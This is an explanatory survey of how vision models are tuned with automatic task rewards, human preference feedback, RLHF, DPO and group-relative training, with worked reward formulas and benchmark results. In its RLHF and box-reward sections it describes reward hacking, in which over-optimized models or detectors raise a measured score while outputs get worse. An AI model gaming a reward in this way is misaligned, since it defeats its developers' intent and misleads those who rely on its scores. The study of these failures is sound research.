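# Combining automatic reward signals with human feedback in vision models

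## Automatic rewards, human feedback and the proposal to join them

Computer vision models either interpret images, for example by locating the cars in a photograph, or generate them from a text prompt. Developers train both kinds on large collections of examples and can then tune them by reinforcement learning. In this step, the model produces outputs, each output receives a score (the reward), and the training procedure makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

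The reward can come from a program or from people. A *task reward* is a score that a program computes for an output, using a reference answer or a fixed check, with no person involved during training. *Human preference feedback* is people's judgments of outputs, usually of which of two outputs for the same input is better. Chatbot developers use both. In February 2023, a group at Google showed that task rewards improve several kinds of vision model, and named human feedback as a reward still to be tried.

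### What the models put out, and how a program scores it

An object detector outputs a list of rectangular boxes, each with a label such as "dog" and usually a confidence score. A segmentation model labels every pixel as, for example, road, sky or person, and panoptic segmentation also separates one person from the next. A colorization model adds color to a grayscale photograph. A captioning model writes a sentence about an image, and a vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers questions about the images in text. A text-to-image model generates a new image from text.

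For boxes and pixel labels there is normally a reference answer that a person drew, and the usual way to compare the two is intersection over union (IoU):

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area that the two regions share}}{\text{area that they cover together}}$$

Suppose the true box is 10 pixels by 10 and the predicted box is the same size but 5 pixels too far to the right. They share 50 pixels and together cover 150, so the IoU is only 0.33, even though the predicted box covers half of the true one. If the error is one pixel, the IoU is 90/110, or 0.82. The same one-pixel error on a 4 by 4 box gives 12/20, or 0.6, so it is harder to score well on small objects. Two standard scores are based on IoU. For segmentation, mIoU averages it over the classes. For detection, mean average precision (mAP) counts a box as correct when its IoU with a true box passes a threshold, and is higher when the model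 finds more of the objects and ranks correct boxes above incorrect ones.

This scheme doesn't suit colorizing photographs or generating pictures. A shirt that appears gray in an old black-and-white photograph could have been red or green, and a request for a picture of a harbor has no single correct image against which to measure overlap.

### Imitation and intended use

These models are usually trained by imitation. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded answers as probable as possible, so the method is called maximum likelihood. *Tuning computer vision models with task rewards* (Pinto, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2023), the Google paper, contrasts this with the task risk, its term for how well the model performs in its intended use, because a model can be very good at imitation and still mediocre in that use.

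The detector built by Pinto and colleagues writes each box coordinate as one of 1,000 discrete values. Likelihood training penalizes it only for the probability it fails to put on the right value, so a guess one step away is penalized as heavily as a guess on the other side of the image, even though the near miss gives an almost perfect box. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) made the same complaint about text. Maximum likelihood does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice between synonyms, and it pushes a model to reproduce the poor examples in its training set along with the good ones. In colorization, Pinto and colleagues report that imitation yields plausible pictures that are often faded, though a user may well want vivid ones.

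More examples might close the gap, but Pinto and colleagues found it hard to know which examples to collect to produce a given effect. The outputs that need correcting are the bad ones to which the model assigns high probability, and finding them requires examining what the model produces.

### How chatbot developers use human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to score well under a reward learned from people's judgments. The best-known version comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI used it to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. This version has three steps.

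1. Examples. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This set held about 13,000 prompts.
2. Comparisons. On a set of 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. From the pairs the researchers trained a *reward model*, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and puts out one number, a prediction of how much people would like the answer.
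3. Reinforcement learning. The model answered prompts from a third set of 31,000, for which no human labels existed. The reward model scored the answers in place of people, and training raised the scores.

The link between rankings and numbers in step 2 is the Bradley-Terry model. It takes the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B to be the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

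$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 0.73. A gap of two points gives 0.88, and no gap gives 0.5. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction as 2 and 1. Training the reward model minimizes $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $w$ is the answer that people preferred and $l$ is the one they rejected. This loss is 0.31 when the preferred answer leads by one point and 1.31 when it trails by one point, so most of the correction goes to pairs that the reward model ranks in the wrong order. The model cannot rank every pair correctly, because the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

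Step 3 needs a restraint. The quantity that training maximizes is the reward model's score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to output $y$ for input $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start loses 0.23 points. Averaged over the model's answers, the penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the answers varied and close to the sort of answer that the reward model was trained on.

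They also tested the effect of loosening the restraint by tuning a series of summarizing models progressively harder against one reward model and asking people to judge the results. Light tuning improved the summaries. Further tuning made them worse while the predicted preference stayed high, and under the heaviest tuning the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

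This is *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward by exploiting its flaws while the output gets no better, or gets worse, for its intended use. Formulas can be hacked too. If a reward counts the objects a detector finds and doesn't penalize wrong boxes, the detector can raise it by covering the image with boxes. When Stiennon and colleagues selected summaries by ROUGE, a standard formula that counts words shared with a reference summary, quality peaked sooner and at a lower level than when they selected by the reward model.

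With this restraint, the method worked well for its time. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

### Three training rules

Pinto and colleagues chose REINFORCE, the oldest and simplest way to use a reward, for vision. The model samples an output, and training raises that output's probability if its reward is above a baseline and lowers it if the reward is below, in proportion to the difference. Their baseline is usually the reward of a second sample for the same image. If the sampled box has an IoU of 0.7 and the second sample has 0.5, the update has weight +0.2; if the values are swapped, the weight is −0.2. REINFORCE needs only the reward's value, not how a small change in the output would change it, so the reward can be a formula with many thresholds and matching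 steps.

Group-relative training samples several outputs for each input and rewards each by how it compares with the rest. The best-known form is GRPO, which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) to avoid training a second large network to supply the baseline. Each output's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. With IoU as the reward, four boxes scoring 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 get advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If all four get the same reward, the model learns nothing from comparing them.

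Direct preference optimization (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, does away with the separate reward model. The penalized objective of step 3 has an exact solution, in which each output's probability is its probability under the starting model times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the total is one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + (\text{a term that depends only on } x)$$

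Bradley-Terry uses only differences between outputs for the same input, so the last term cancels. The first term then serves as the output's score. With $s_w$ for the score of the preferred output and $s_l$ for that of the rejected one, the comparisons can train the model directly through the same loss that would have trained a reward model:

$$-\log \sigma(s_w - s_l)$$

Each update makes the preferred output more likely and the rejected one less likely, with more weight on pairs the model still ranks incorrectly. With $\beta = 0.1$, doubling the probability of the preferred output and halving that of the rejected one produces a gap of only 0.14, or a predicted preference of 53%, so training continues to widen the gap. The standard method takes little compute because it uses a fixed set of comparisons and samples no new outputs during training. This also means that a task reward can affect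 training only by determining which output in a pair counts as preferred.

### The combination in chatbots today

Language-model developers now make heavy use of task rewards, which they call verifiable rewards. A program checks whether the answer to a math problem matches the known one, or whether generated code passes its tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, also lists box overlap as a verifiable reward. Rubric rewards are a newer type that falls between program checks and human feedback. They break quality into written criteria, and an AI judge assesses each one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) names them alongside RLHF and verifiable rewards.

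*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a mixture of rule-based rewards and reward models. In the last training stage, rules scored the answers to math, coding and logic problems, and reward models for helpfulness and safety scored the answers to general requests. The preferences used were only partly human, if at all, because another DeepSeek model judged the 66,000 pairs behind the helpfulness model. People still supply such judgments elsewhere. For example, Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists preference selection among the jobs of its crowd workers.

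Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured what each signal contributes in *Where and What to Reward?* They trained the same small language model several times on 5,000 prompts, changing only the prompts and the reward between runs. They tested the trained models on MATH500, a set of math problems, and AlpacaEval 2, which gives the share of open-ended requests on which an AI judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer, adjusted for answer length.

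| Training, per Yin and colleagues | MATH500 (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| Verifier on math prompts | 79.8 | 29.9 |
| Reward model on chat prompts | 79.2 | 61.2 |
| Verifier on math half, reward model on chat half | 81.0 | 46.5 |
| Reward model on both halves | 78.6 | 54.0 |

The reward model's scores were divided by 20 before the two rewards were mixed, because they are on a different scale from a verifier's 0 or 1. Adding a preference score to an IoU requires the same kind of adjustment.

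These mixtures mostly use both signals in the same training run but on different outputs. For example, a rule scores math answers while a reward model scores chat answers. Methods for scoring one output both ways are less developed, and Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026) observe in *G3PO* that researchers rarely go beyond a weighted sum of the two. The distinction matters for vision because a user may care about both the accuracy and the look of a single mask.

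### The proposal of February 2023

Pinto and colleagues took a step from chatbot training, reinforcement learning after imitation, and applied it to detection, panoptic segmentation, colorization and captioning. They computed the rewards with a program, and no human judged an output during training. They wrote that because REINFORCE needs only a numerical reward, "one can use user feedback as reward", and they listed human feedback among the rewards left to future work. They also warned about reward hacking, since a higher reward does not guarantee a better result in use.

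Press coverage tied the work more closely to ChatGPT than the experiments warranted. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's training method could advance computer vision* called combining these reward signals with human feedback the next step, which is a fair reading of where the researchers hoped to go. But the article mistakenly presented robot grasping as a use for RLHF. Pinto and colleagues suggest tuning a robot's scene-understanding model for the probability of a successful grasp, which can be measured without human judgment. Elsewhere in the paper, they list human feedback and "holistic system performance" as separate examples of rewards that are hard to specify, and grasping belongs with the latter. A grasp reward requires a robot or a simulator and many attempts, while RLHF requires annotators and, usually, a reward model.

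### Why want both

Some goals can't be captured by a formula. For colorization, Pinto and colleagues designed a reward that increases with the share of vivid pixels and the variety of hues, but a portrait with a green face could score well on it. The problem is worse for generated pictures, because much of what people want is for them to look good.

Where a formula does exist, it misses part of what users care about. If a pedestrian fills 1,000 pixels, a mask that is slightly too thin all the way round and a mask that leaves out a hand could each miss 50 of those pixels, and both would have an IoU of 0.95. Formulas can also become less useful as models improve. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed with their labelers about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained by imitation, but only about 50% of the time, which is chance level, on summaries from the model they had tuned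 with human feedback.

Human judgments alone are also insufficient, because they are scarce and the reward models that stand in for them are easy to exploit. Stiennon and colleagues needed thousands of labeler hours for a training set on one narrow task. *What Broke & Why* points out that a program returns the same score every time at almost no cost. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage, having found that longer use may lead to reward hacking.

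Yin and colleagues' table gives a reason to doubt that both signals are needed. Their reward model, which never saw a reference answer, produced almost the whole gain in mathematics by itself, and they suggest that a strong preference model may already encode a good deal about correctness. If that held for vision, a good enough reward model would make the IoU term nearly redundant. This seems less likely, at least for boxes and masks, because an error of a few pixels lowers IoU, but people comparing two outputs at a glance may miss it. If they do, their votes can't train a reward model to detect it.

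## Training a vision model on an automatic reward

In the method Pinto and colleagues published in 2023, a vision model first learns to imitate labeled examples. It then trains on a task reward. In this second stage, a program uses the labels only to score the model's outputs.

### The 2023 method step by step

The imitation stage is ordinary maximum likelihood training. The reward stage uses REINFORCE with a second sampled output as the baseline, so the difference between the two scores sets the weight of each update. This rests on an identity for the gradient of the average reward:

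$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\left[R(x,y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\left[R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log P(y \mid x; \theta)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ an output, $\theta$ the model's weights and $R$ the reward. The left side is the direction to change the weights to increase the average reward. Computing it directly would require evaluating every possible output. The right side is an average over outputs sampled from the model, so each sample gives a noisy but unbiased estimate. Subtracting the second output's score removes much of the noise and introduces no bias, because $\nabla_\theta \log P$ averages to zero over the model's samples. Without the subtraction, almost any list of boxes for an image with ten easy objects would get a large positive score, and each update would make whichever list the model sampled more likely.

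One reward for detection is the number of true objects that the boxes match, minus 0.3 for every duplicate, which is a box on an object that another box has already matched. Suppose a photograph shows five dogs. The first sampled list finds four of them but boxes two of those twice, so it scores 4 − 0.6 = 3.4. The second list finds three dogs with no duplicates and scores 3.0. The update is weighted by the difference, +0.4, and makes the whole first list more likely, including its duplicates. The duplicates disappear only gradually, as other samples find the same four dogs without duplicates and score 4.0.

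Pinto and colleagues think that reinforcement learning without the imitation stage would most likely be infeasible, because the space of outputs is very large and rewards in it are sparse. A single box has four coordinates with 1,000 possible values each, which gives $10^{12}$ combinations before counting the class label. An untrained model would draw boxes at random, so both lists would nearly always score zero. With no difference between the scores, training would not change the model.

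A vision model trained by imitation can already produce good outputs. Pinto and colleagues found excellent captions in a pool of more than 100 sampled from such a model, but they couldn't find these by picking the most probable caption, even from a pool of 10,000. Reward tuning made such captions common, raising the share of samples with an expected score above 125 on the captioning measure from less than 5% to more than half.

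Unlike the chatbot recipe, the method has no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Pinto and colleagues saw no need for one in these tasks, and suspect this is partly because the starting model was already good. Sampling adds the most time, because a model that writes its output token by token takes much longer to produce a sequence than to compute the probability of a given one.

### Rewards and results in 2023

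REINFORCE needs a score for each output, but mAP and panoptic quality (the usual metric for panoptic segmentation) are calculated over a whole dataset. Pinto and colleagues therefore replaced them with rewards that a program can compute for one image.

| Task | Reward for one output | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, for recall | Matched objects − 0.3 × duplicates | Average recall (%) | 54.4 | 68.4 |
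| Detection, for mAP | The same, averaged over IoU thresholds and weighted by class | mAP (%) | 39.2 | 54.3 |
| Panoptic segmentation | Summed IoU of matched segments − 0.3 × unmatched predictions | Panoptic quality (%) | 43.1 | 46.1 |
| Captioning, smaller model | CIDEr | CIDEr | 120.0 | 134.5 |
| Colorization | Share of vivid pixels × hue entropy | The reward itself | 0.41 | 1.79 |

Detection improved most. Pix2seq, an earlier detector that also writes boxes as a sequence, reached 47.1 mAP at the same model size using several hand-made tricks. Recall is the share of true objects found, while mAP also depends on the detector's confidence in each box. Pinto and colleagues trained those confidences with an ordinary supervised loss, rather than the reward, to predict the IoU of the sampled boxes.

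The recall reward doesn't penalize a box around a patch of empty wall, because the box doesn't duplicate a match. The damage is limited because the output has room for only 600 tokens, or 100 boxes at six tokens each. In the mAP version, a stray box should also get a low confidence and rank near the bottom, which reduces its effect.

Panoptic quality divides the summed IoU of the matched segments by the number of matches plus half the number of false and missed segments. The reward leaves out the division and instead subtracts 0.3 from the summed IoU for each false segment. Three matches at IoU 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and one false segment therefore give a reward of 2.4 − 0.3 = 2.1. A missed segment lowers the reward only by the IoU it would have added. Pinto and colleagues plotted rewards against dataset metrics during training, for detection and segmentation, and found no significant divergence.

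CIDEr measures how many word sequences a caption shares with several reference captions that people wrote for the same image, and gives less weight to sequences that are common across the dataset. A caption gains nothing for correctly mentioning something the references leave out. Tuning on CIDEr was already standard practice in captioning, and Pinto and colleagues included it for completeness.

Colorization is the weakest case, because the reward was a proxy for taste. The program converts the picture to a color space with one lightness channel and two color channels, $a$ and $b$. A pixel counts as vivid if $a^2 + b^2 > 10$, which on the usual scale excludes little more than gray. Hue entropy measures how evenly the colors spread over seven bins, and its maximum is 1.95 in natural logarithms. Over 1,000 training steps, the share of vivid pixels rose from 0.46 to 0.97 and the entropy from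 1.03 to 1.84. The reward takes no account of what the photograph shows, and the only evidence that the pictures improved is a set of examples. Pinto and colleagues report no study in which people compared them.

### Box rewards in vision-language models

Since 2025 most of this work has moved to vision-language models, which write boxes as part of a text answer. In *Visual-RFT*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) applied group-relative training to such models, using a reward with three parts. The first is the average IoU of the predicted boxes, where a box that matches no object above an IoU threshold counts as zero. The second rewards high confidence on matched boxes and low confidence on unmatched ones. The third is a format reward for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the required tags.

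The method works with very few labels. In *Visual-RFT++*, the extended version, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model on eight object categories with eight images each. Its mAP on those categories rose from 19.6 to 47.4, while training it to imitate the same labels reached 30.2. When the model was trained on 48 categories and tested on 17 others, its mAP rose from 9.6 to 27.9, compared with 16.7 for imitation. A 7-billion-parameter model gained less on the unseen categories, rising from 25.0 to 32.3. In the eight-category test, halving the weight of one part of the reward lowered the mAP from 47.4 to 44.0 for the IoU part, 45.0 for confidence and 45.7 for format.

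It is less clear whether the written reasoning helps. Liu and colleagues credit it with improving localization. *TARS* (2026), which adapts models to specialized image domains, cites studies in which reasoning did not consistently improve perception, and trains the model to answer directly.

A more basic problem is that the IoU part averages only over the boxes the model draws, so it ignores objects the model misses. With five objects in the picture, one box at IoU 0.9 gets a higher reward than five boxes at 0.8. This may matter little when each query asks for one category and most pictures contain one or two examples of it, but in a crowded picture it rewards the model for leaving objects out. *TARS* and *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) both divide by the number of predicted boxes or the number of true ones, whichever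 is larger, so that misses and extra boxes both lower the reward. They also match each true object to at most one prediction, because otherwise a model could get credit for the same object several times by drawing near-identical boxes.

### Learning how many boxes to draw

*Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* (2025), which introduced the detector Rex-Omni, explains why counts matter so much. During imitation training, the model predicts each box given the true preceding boxes, and the list always has the right length, so the model never has to decide when to stop. As a result, in use it stops too early or draws the same object again with slightly shifted coordinates.

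Rex-Omni's reward treats IoU as partial credit in an F1 score, which balances precision (the share of predictions that are right) and recall. On COCO, a standard detection benchmark, reinforcement learning raised F1 at an IoU threshold of 0.5 from 68.2 to 72.0, with precision up 6.2 points and recall up 1.7. At the very strict threshold of 0.95, F1 rose only from 15.8 to 15.9. So the reward mostly corrected how many boxes the model drew, and did little for the exact position of their edges. The reward stage used 66,000 examples and took about a day on eight GPUs, compared with 22 million examples and eight days on 64 GPUs for the imitation stage before it.

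The closest successor to the 2023 paper is Chaybouti, Dahou and colleagues (2026), in *Falcon Perception-HD*, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. They tuned a model with only 0.6 billion parameters for scenes with hundreds of objects, on a reward that does nothing but count errors:

$$r = -(\text{missed objects} + 0.3 \times \text{false boxes})$$

A prediction matches an object if their IoU exceeds 0.5, and a closer fit doesn't increase the reward. The penalty for a missed object is over three times that for a false box because the model's main failure in crowded scenes was stopping early. In a scene with 200 objects, finding 160 with 50 false boxes scores −55, slightly better than the −56 for finding 150 with 20 false boxes.

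On the crowded part of Chaybouti and colleagues' benchmark, reinforcement learning raised F1 from 72.3 to 80.5. The gain grew with the number of objects, from 1.5 points in images with at most two to 21.5 points in images with more than 300. They also trained the same starting model by imitation on the same new data, a comparison that most such papers lack. Imitation raised F1 in crowded scenes too, to 77.3, but it produced more duplicate masks. With one of the usual clean-up steps switched off, 35% of the original model's masks were redundant, compared with 46% after further imitation and 3% after reinforcement learning. The reduction in duplicates therefore came from the reward and not from the new data.

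Long lists also required a change to the training rule. Standard GRPO divides each output's contribution by its length, so a token in a short output counts for more than a token in a long one. A complete answer for a crowded scene can exceed 30,000 tokens, and dividing by length would have favored short, incomplete answers. Chaybouti and colleagues divide by a fixed constant instead.

They tried finer rewards too, including an F1 score and the panoptic reward from 2023, and neither gave a consistent improvement. Liang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *WeVisOne-VL*, chose the opposite approach and made the reward more sensitive to tight boxes:

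$$r = \frac{2 \sum \text{IoU}^3}{N_{\text{true}} + N_{\text{predicted}}}$$

The sum runs over matched pairs, and the $N$s are the numbers of true and predicted boxes. Cubing turns an IoU of 0.8 into 0.51 and one of 0.9 into 0.73, so improving a box from 0.8 to 0.9 adds more than twice as much reward as under plain IoU. The two results may not conflict, because the Falcon model chose its box sizes deterministically during training, which left less variation in size for a tight-box reward to reinforce.

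WeVisOne-VL, from Tencent's WeChat group, has the strongest results of these box-reward models on general detection. The 4-billion-parameter version's F1, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, is 57.1 on COCO and 71.3 on Dense200, a set of crowded images. Rex-Omni scores 52.9 and 58.3. At the 0.95 threshold on Dense200, WeVisOne-VL scores 23.2 and Rex-Omni 10.3, which is consistent with the cubed IoU having its intended effect. But these are comparisons of finished systems, and WeVisOne-VL learned from about 100 million annotated images before the reward stage, so the results don't show how much of the lead comes from the reward.

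These formulas are easiest to compare on one example, an image with five well-separated objects and three possible answers. The numbers below leave out the confidence and format parts, and a duplicate is assumed to earn no IoU of its own.

| Reward | One box, IoU 0.9 | Five boxes, IoU 0.8 | Those five, each drawn twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinto and colleagues, recall | 1.0 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Liu and colleagues, average IoU | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
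| *TARS*, larger count | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction*, F1 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Chaybouti and colleagues, error count | −4.0 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Liang and colleagues, cubed IoU | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

Group-relative training rescales rewards within each group, so the rewards' different ranges don't matter, but the order and spacing of their scores do. Only the average IoU ranks the single box first. The error count and the recall reward rank the duplicated list far above the single box, which suits a model that tends to stop early.

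### What box rewards leave out

Training on an automatic reward may not improve abilities that the reward doesn't measure. *Train the Agent, Not the Expert* (2026) describes a model that calls specialized vision tools. For counting tasks, its reward compared the predicted number of objects with the true number. Reinforcement learning slightly lowered the model's F1 on Dense200, from 68.7 to 67.5. The likely explanation, according to the paper, is that the reward never assessed where the boxes were.

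The choice of training requests can matter as much as the reward formula. Before listing any objects, the Falcon model outputs a marker for whether the requested object is in the image. Chaybouti and colleagues trained only on requests for objects that were present, so every successful output began with "found" and training kept reinforcing that marker. On a benchmark that includes absent objects, the correlation between the marker and the truth fell from 0.60 to 0.39, while F1 rose from 67.0 to 73.3 because the model drew something more often. Excluding the marker from the training updates brought the correlation back to 0.62. Liang and colleagues instead included requests for absent objects and gave a reward of 1 on these only for an empty answer. On a test made up of such requests, WeVisOne-VL correctly returned nothing 67% of the time, compared with 0.5% for Rex-Omni.

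The choice of images also determines whether the model learns anything, because a group of equally good outputs produces no update. Before the reward stage, Liang and colleagues sampled several answers per image and ranked the images by $4\mu(1-\mu)\sigma$, where $\mu$ is the mean reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. An image with mean 0.5 and deviation 0.3 scores 0.3, while an image the model nearly always solves, with mean 0.95 and deviation 0.05, scores about 0.01.

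Finally, other models increasingly produce the reference answers. For WeVisOne-VL, two detectors proposed boxes, a vision-language model checked them, and people checked only a sample of the results. The IoU then measures agreement with those detectors, including any biases they share. Chaybouti and colleagues had human annotators correct the boxes for their crowded scenes, but they needed only about 2,500 images.

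### Masks

The strongest of these systems produce masks, but their reward doesn't score them. In WeVisOne-VL, the reward scores only the boxes, even on segmentation tasks and on matting, where the output is a soft-edged cutout of the object. A mask that covers some background within its box therefore doesn't change the reward. The Falcon model samples only words and object centers during training, and its mask component stays frozen. Its masks still improved, because each one depends on the center the model has already predicted. Liu and colleagues pass the predicted box to SAM, a separate segmentation model that draws the mask. On a task where the model must work out which object a question refers to, reinforcement learning raised the overlap score of the masks from 25.3 to 34.4, while imitation training left it unchanged.

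The technical reason for this arrangement is that a mask component usually computes its output directly, without sampling, so REINFORCE has no probability to raise or lower. Reinforcement learning is also less necessary for a mask component, because developers can train it on a differentiable approximation of overlap, as Liang and colleagues did during imitation. The 2023 segmentation model could use a mask reward because it wrote the whole segmentation as 256 sampled tokens.

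Other formats, such as the points Rex-Omni can answer with, fall in between. A point earns full reward anywhere inside the object's mask, so the reward doesn't distinguish the center of a cup from its rim. *PointRL* (2026) adds terms for coverage, count and duplicates to such rewards. It also mentions GenSeg-R1, which does feed segmentation quality back into training.

### Detectors and text readers as judges of generated images

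A generated picture has no reference image, so automatic rewards check it against the prompt. GenEval, a benchmark from 2023, runs an object detector over the picture to check whether the requested objects appear in the right number, colors and positions. For prompts that ask for written words, the reward uses a text-reading program (OCR) to compare the letters in the picture with those requested.

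Chen, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *BLIP3o-NEXT*, used both as rewards. Their model generates 729 image tokens, much as a language model generates words, and a diffusion model then renders them as a picture. They applied group-relative training to the part that generates the tokens and kept the renderer frozen. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.91 on GenEval, compared with 0.87 for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen-Image. Because the same kind of check supplied both the training reward and the final grade, the score is weaker evidence of better pictures than it looks. Chen and colleagues regard the design of the reward, not the reinforcement learning algorithm, as the central difficulty.

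Many image generators turn random noise into a picture without writing any tokens. Once the noise is chosen, every step toward the picture is fixed, so the training rule has no probabilities to adjust. Flow-GRPO, a widely used version of group-relative training, creates these probabilities by adding a little randomness to each step.

A detector reward doesn't measure lighting, realism or composition, and the detector's mistakes become part of the training target. GenEval2, the successor to GenEval, replaced the detector with a vision-language model because the detector's scores diverged from human judgments of images from stronger generators. A reward from a text reader measures only the lettering in an image.

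### Programs that check synthetic scenes

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts*, removed the learned judge by restricting what the generator has to draw. The prompts ask for plain colored shapes, such as three red circles to the left of two blue squares. Software lays out a random scene, lists the statements that are true of it, and turns some of them into a prompt. This guarantees that at least one picture satisfies the whole prompt.

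To score an image, ordinary code separates the pixels by color, groups connected pixels into objects, and classifies each outline as a circle, square or triangle. A function then tests each requirement. For "left of", it checks whether the average position of one group is left of the other's by a required margin. If the margin is 40 pixels and the circles are only 10 pixels to the left, the requirement fails but earns partial credit of 0.25. The training reward is a weighted sum of the partial credits, multiplied by a penalty factor that stops the generator from perfecting one easy requirement and neglecting the others. The benchmark counts an image as correct only if it meets every requirement.

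Training on easy scenes raised the accuracy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image generator, from 2.8% to 28.3%. Training on scenes as complex as the benchmark's raised it to 46.6%. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 reaches 86.9% without this training, but the newer GPT-Image-2.5 solves only 21.4% of a harder set.

More usefully, the skill carries over to ordinary prompts. Li and colleagues trained the same generator on several rewards and measured each result in several ways. In the table below, HPSv2.1 is a reward model trained on human preferences, and the aesthetic score is another learned measure of appearance.

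| Training reward, per Li and colleagues | GenEval | GenEval2 | Text reading | HPSv2.1 | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.616 | 0.237 | 0.476 | 0.300 | 5.517 |
| Synthetic scenes (easy) | 0.729 | 0.268 | 0.587 | 0.294 | 5.483 |
| GenEval2 | 0.688 | 0.454 | 0.501 | 0.297 | 5.523 |
| Text reading | 0.625 | 0.225 | 0.962 | 0.290 | 5.477 |
| GenEval2 and synthetic scenes | 0.718 | 0.478 | 0.532 | 0.302 | 5.533 |

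Each reward mostly improves its own measure. Training on the text-reading reward doubled the text score but lowered the GenEval2 score and both measures of appearance. Training on synthetic scenes helped with positions and counts, including on prompts about real objects. On 160 prompts from outside the synthetic set, people preferred the trained generator's pictures to the original's 71.6% of the time.

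The reward doesn't measure shading or texture, and after training on it alone, the generator drew a vase as a flat, unshaded shape. Mixing in GenEval2 prompts brought the shading back, and people preferred images from the mixed training to those from training on GenEval2 alone 58.6% of the time. The programs cover only eight colors, three shapes and plain backgrounds, so they can't check details such as whether a hand has five fingers.

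### Trained verifiers

Developers can train a network to check whether a picture meets a request when no pixel program can. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Jev Rewards*, did this for pictures that combine several people or objects from reference photographs. In the typical failure, the right person holds the wrong dog while the right dog stands nearby. Such a picture would pass separate checks for the person, the dog and the act of holding.

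The method turns each prompt into a fixed list of yes/no questions before training starts. The correct answer to a question such as "Does the reference person hold the reference dog?" is yes only if both identities and the action are right. A vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 2,477 labeled examples, takes the references and the new picture as input and outputs a probability of "yes" for each question. The reward is the average of these probabilities, a soft version of a rubric reward.

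The verifier's accuracy on test questions, averaged over true and false cases, was 95.2%, compared with 84.1% for the same model without fine-tuning. Using the verifier as the reward for 30 updates on 200 training tasks raised the generator's score from 41.8 to 52.5 out of 100. The score rose almost as much, to 51.8, when the reward was a simple rating of each picture by a much larger model with 27 billion parameters. Each reward was tested in only one training run, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

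High accuracy on single questions doesn't guarantee a good ranking of pictures. If six questions get 0.95 and the question about the dog gets 0.05, the average is still 0.82. On 126 pairs of pictures, the average matched people's rankings 63.5% of the time and the larger model's rating matched them 60.3% of the time, a difference well within the margin of error. The picture that the verifier ranked first had a serious identity error in 47.6% of tasks, slightly more often than the larger model's choice, although the questions were designed to check identity. GPT-5.4 wrote the questions, supplied the initial labels for the verifier and graded the final pictures, so its preferences may affect the whole result. Li and colleagues say that the trained generators still need an independent human evaluation.

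## What to ask people about an image, and what the answers cost

People can draw the right answer for a vision model, check or correct an answer it proposes, or say which of two answers is better. Automatic rewards depend on this work too, because a program can compute IoU only against a box or mask that somebody drew or approved. The forms of feedback differ in how long they take to give, how much information they provide for training, and how often a second person would respond the same way.

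### Drawing boxes and masks

To draw a box the traditional way, an annotator clicks on one corner, drags to the opposite one and adjusts the sides. The corners usually lie outside the object, so the annotator has to imagine where they belong. In *Extreme clicking for efficient object annotation*, Papadopoulos, Uijlings and colleagues (2017) instead asked people to click on the object's top, bottom, leftmost and rightmost points. This took 7 seconds per box, compared with a reference time of 34.5 seconds for the traditional method (25.5 to draw the box and 9 to check it). Detectors trained on the new boxes were as accurate as those trained on traditional ones. Google later used the four clicks for 90% of the boxes in a much larger dataset, with an average time of 7.4 seconds per box (*The Open Images Dataset V4*, 2018).

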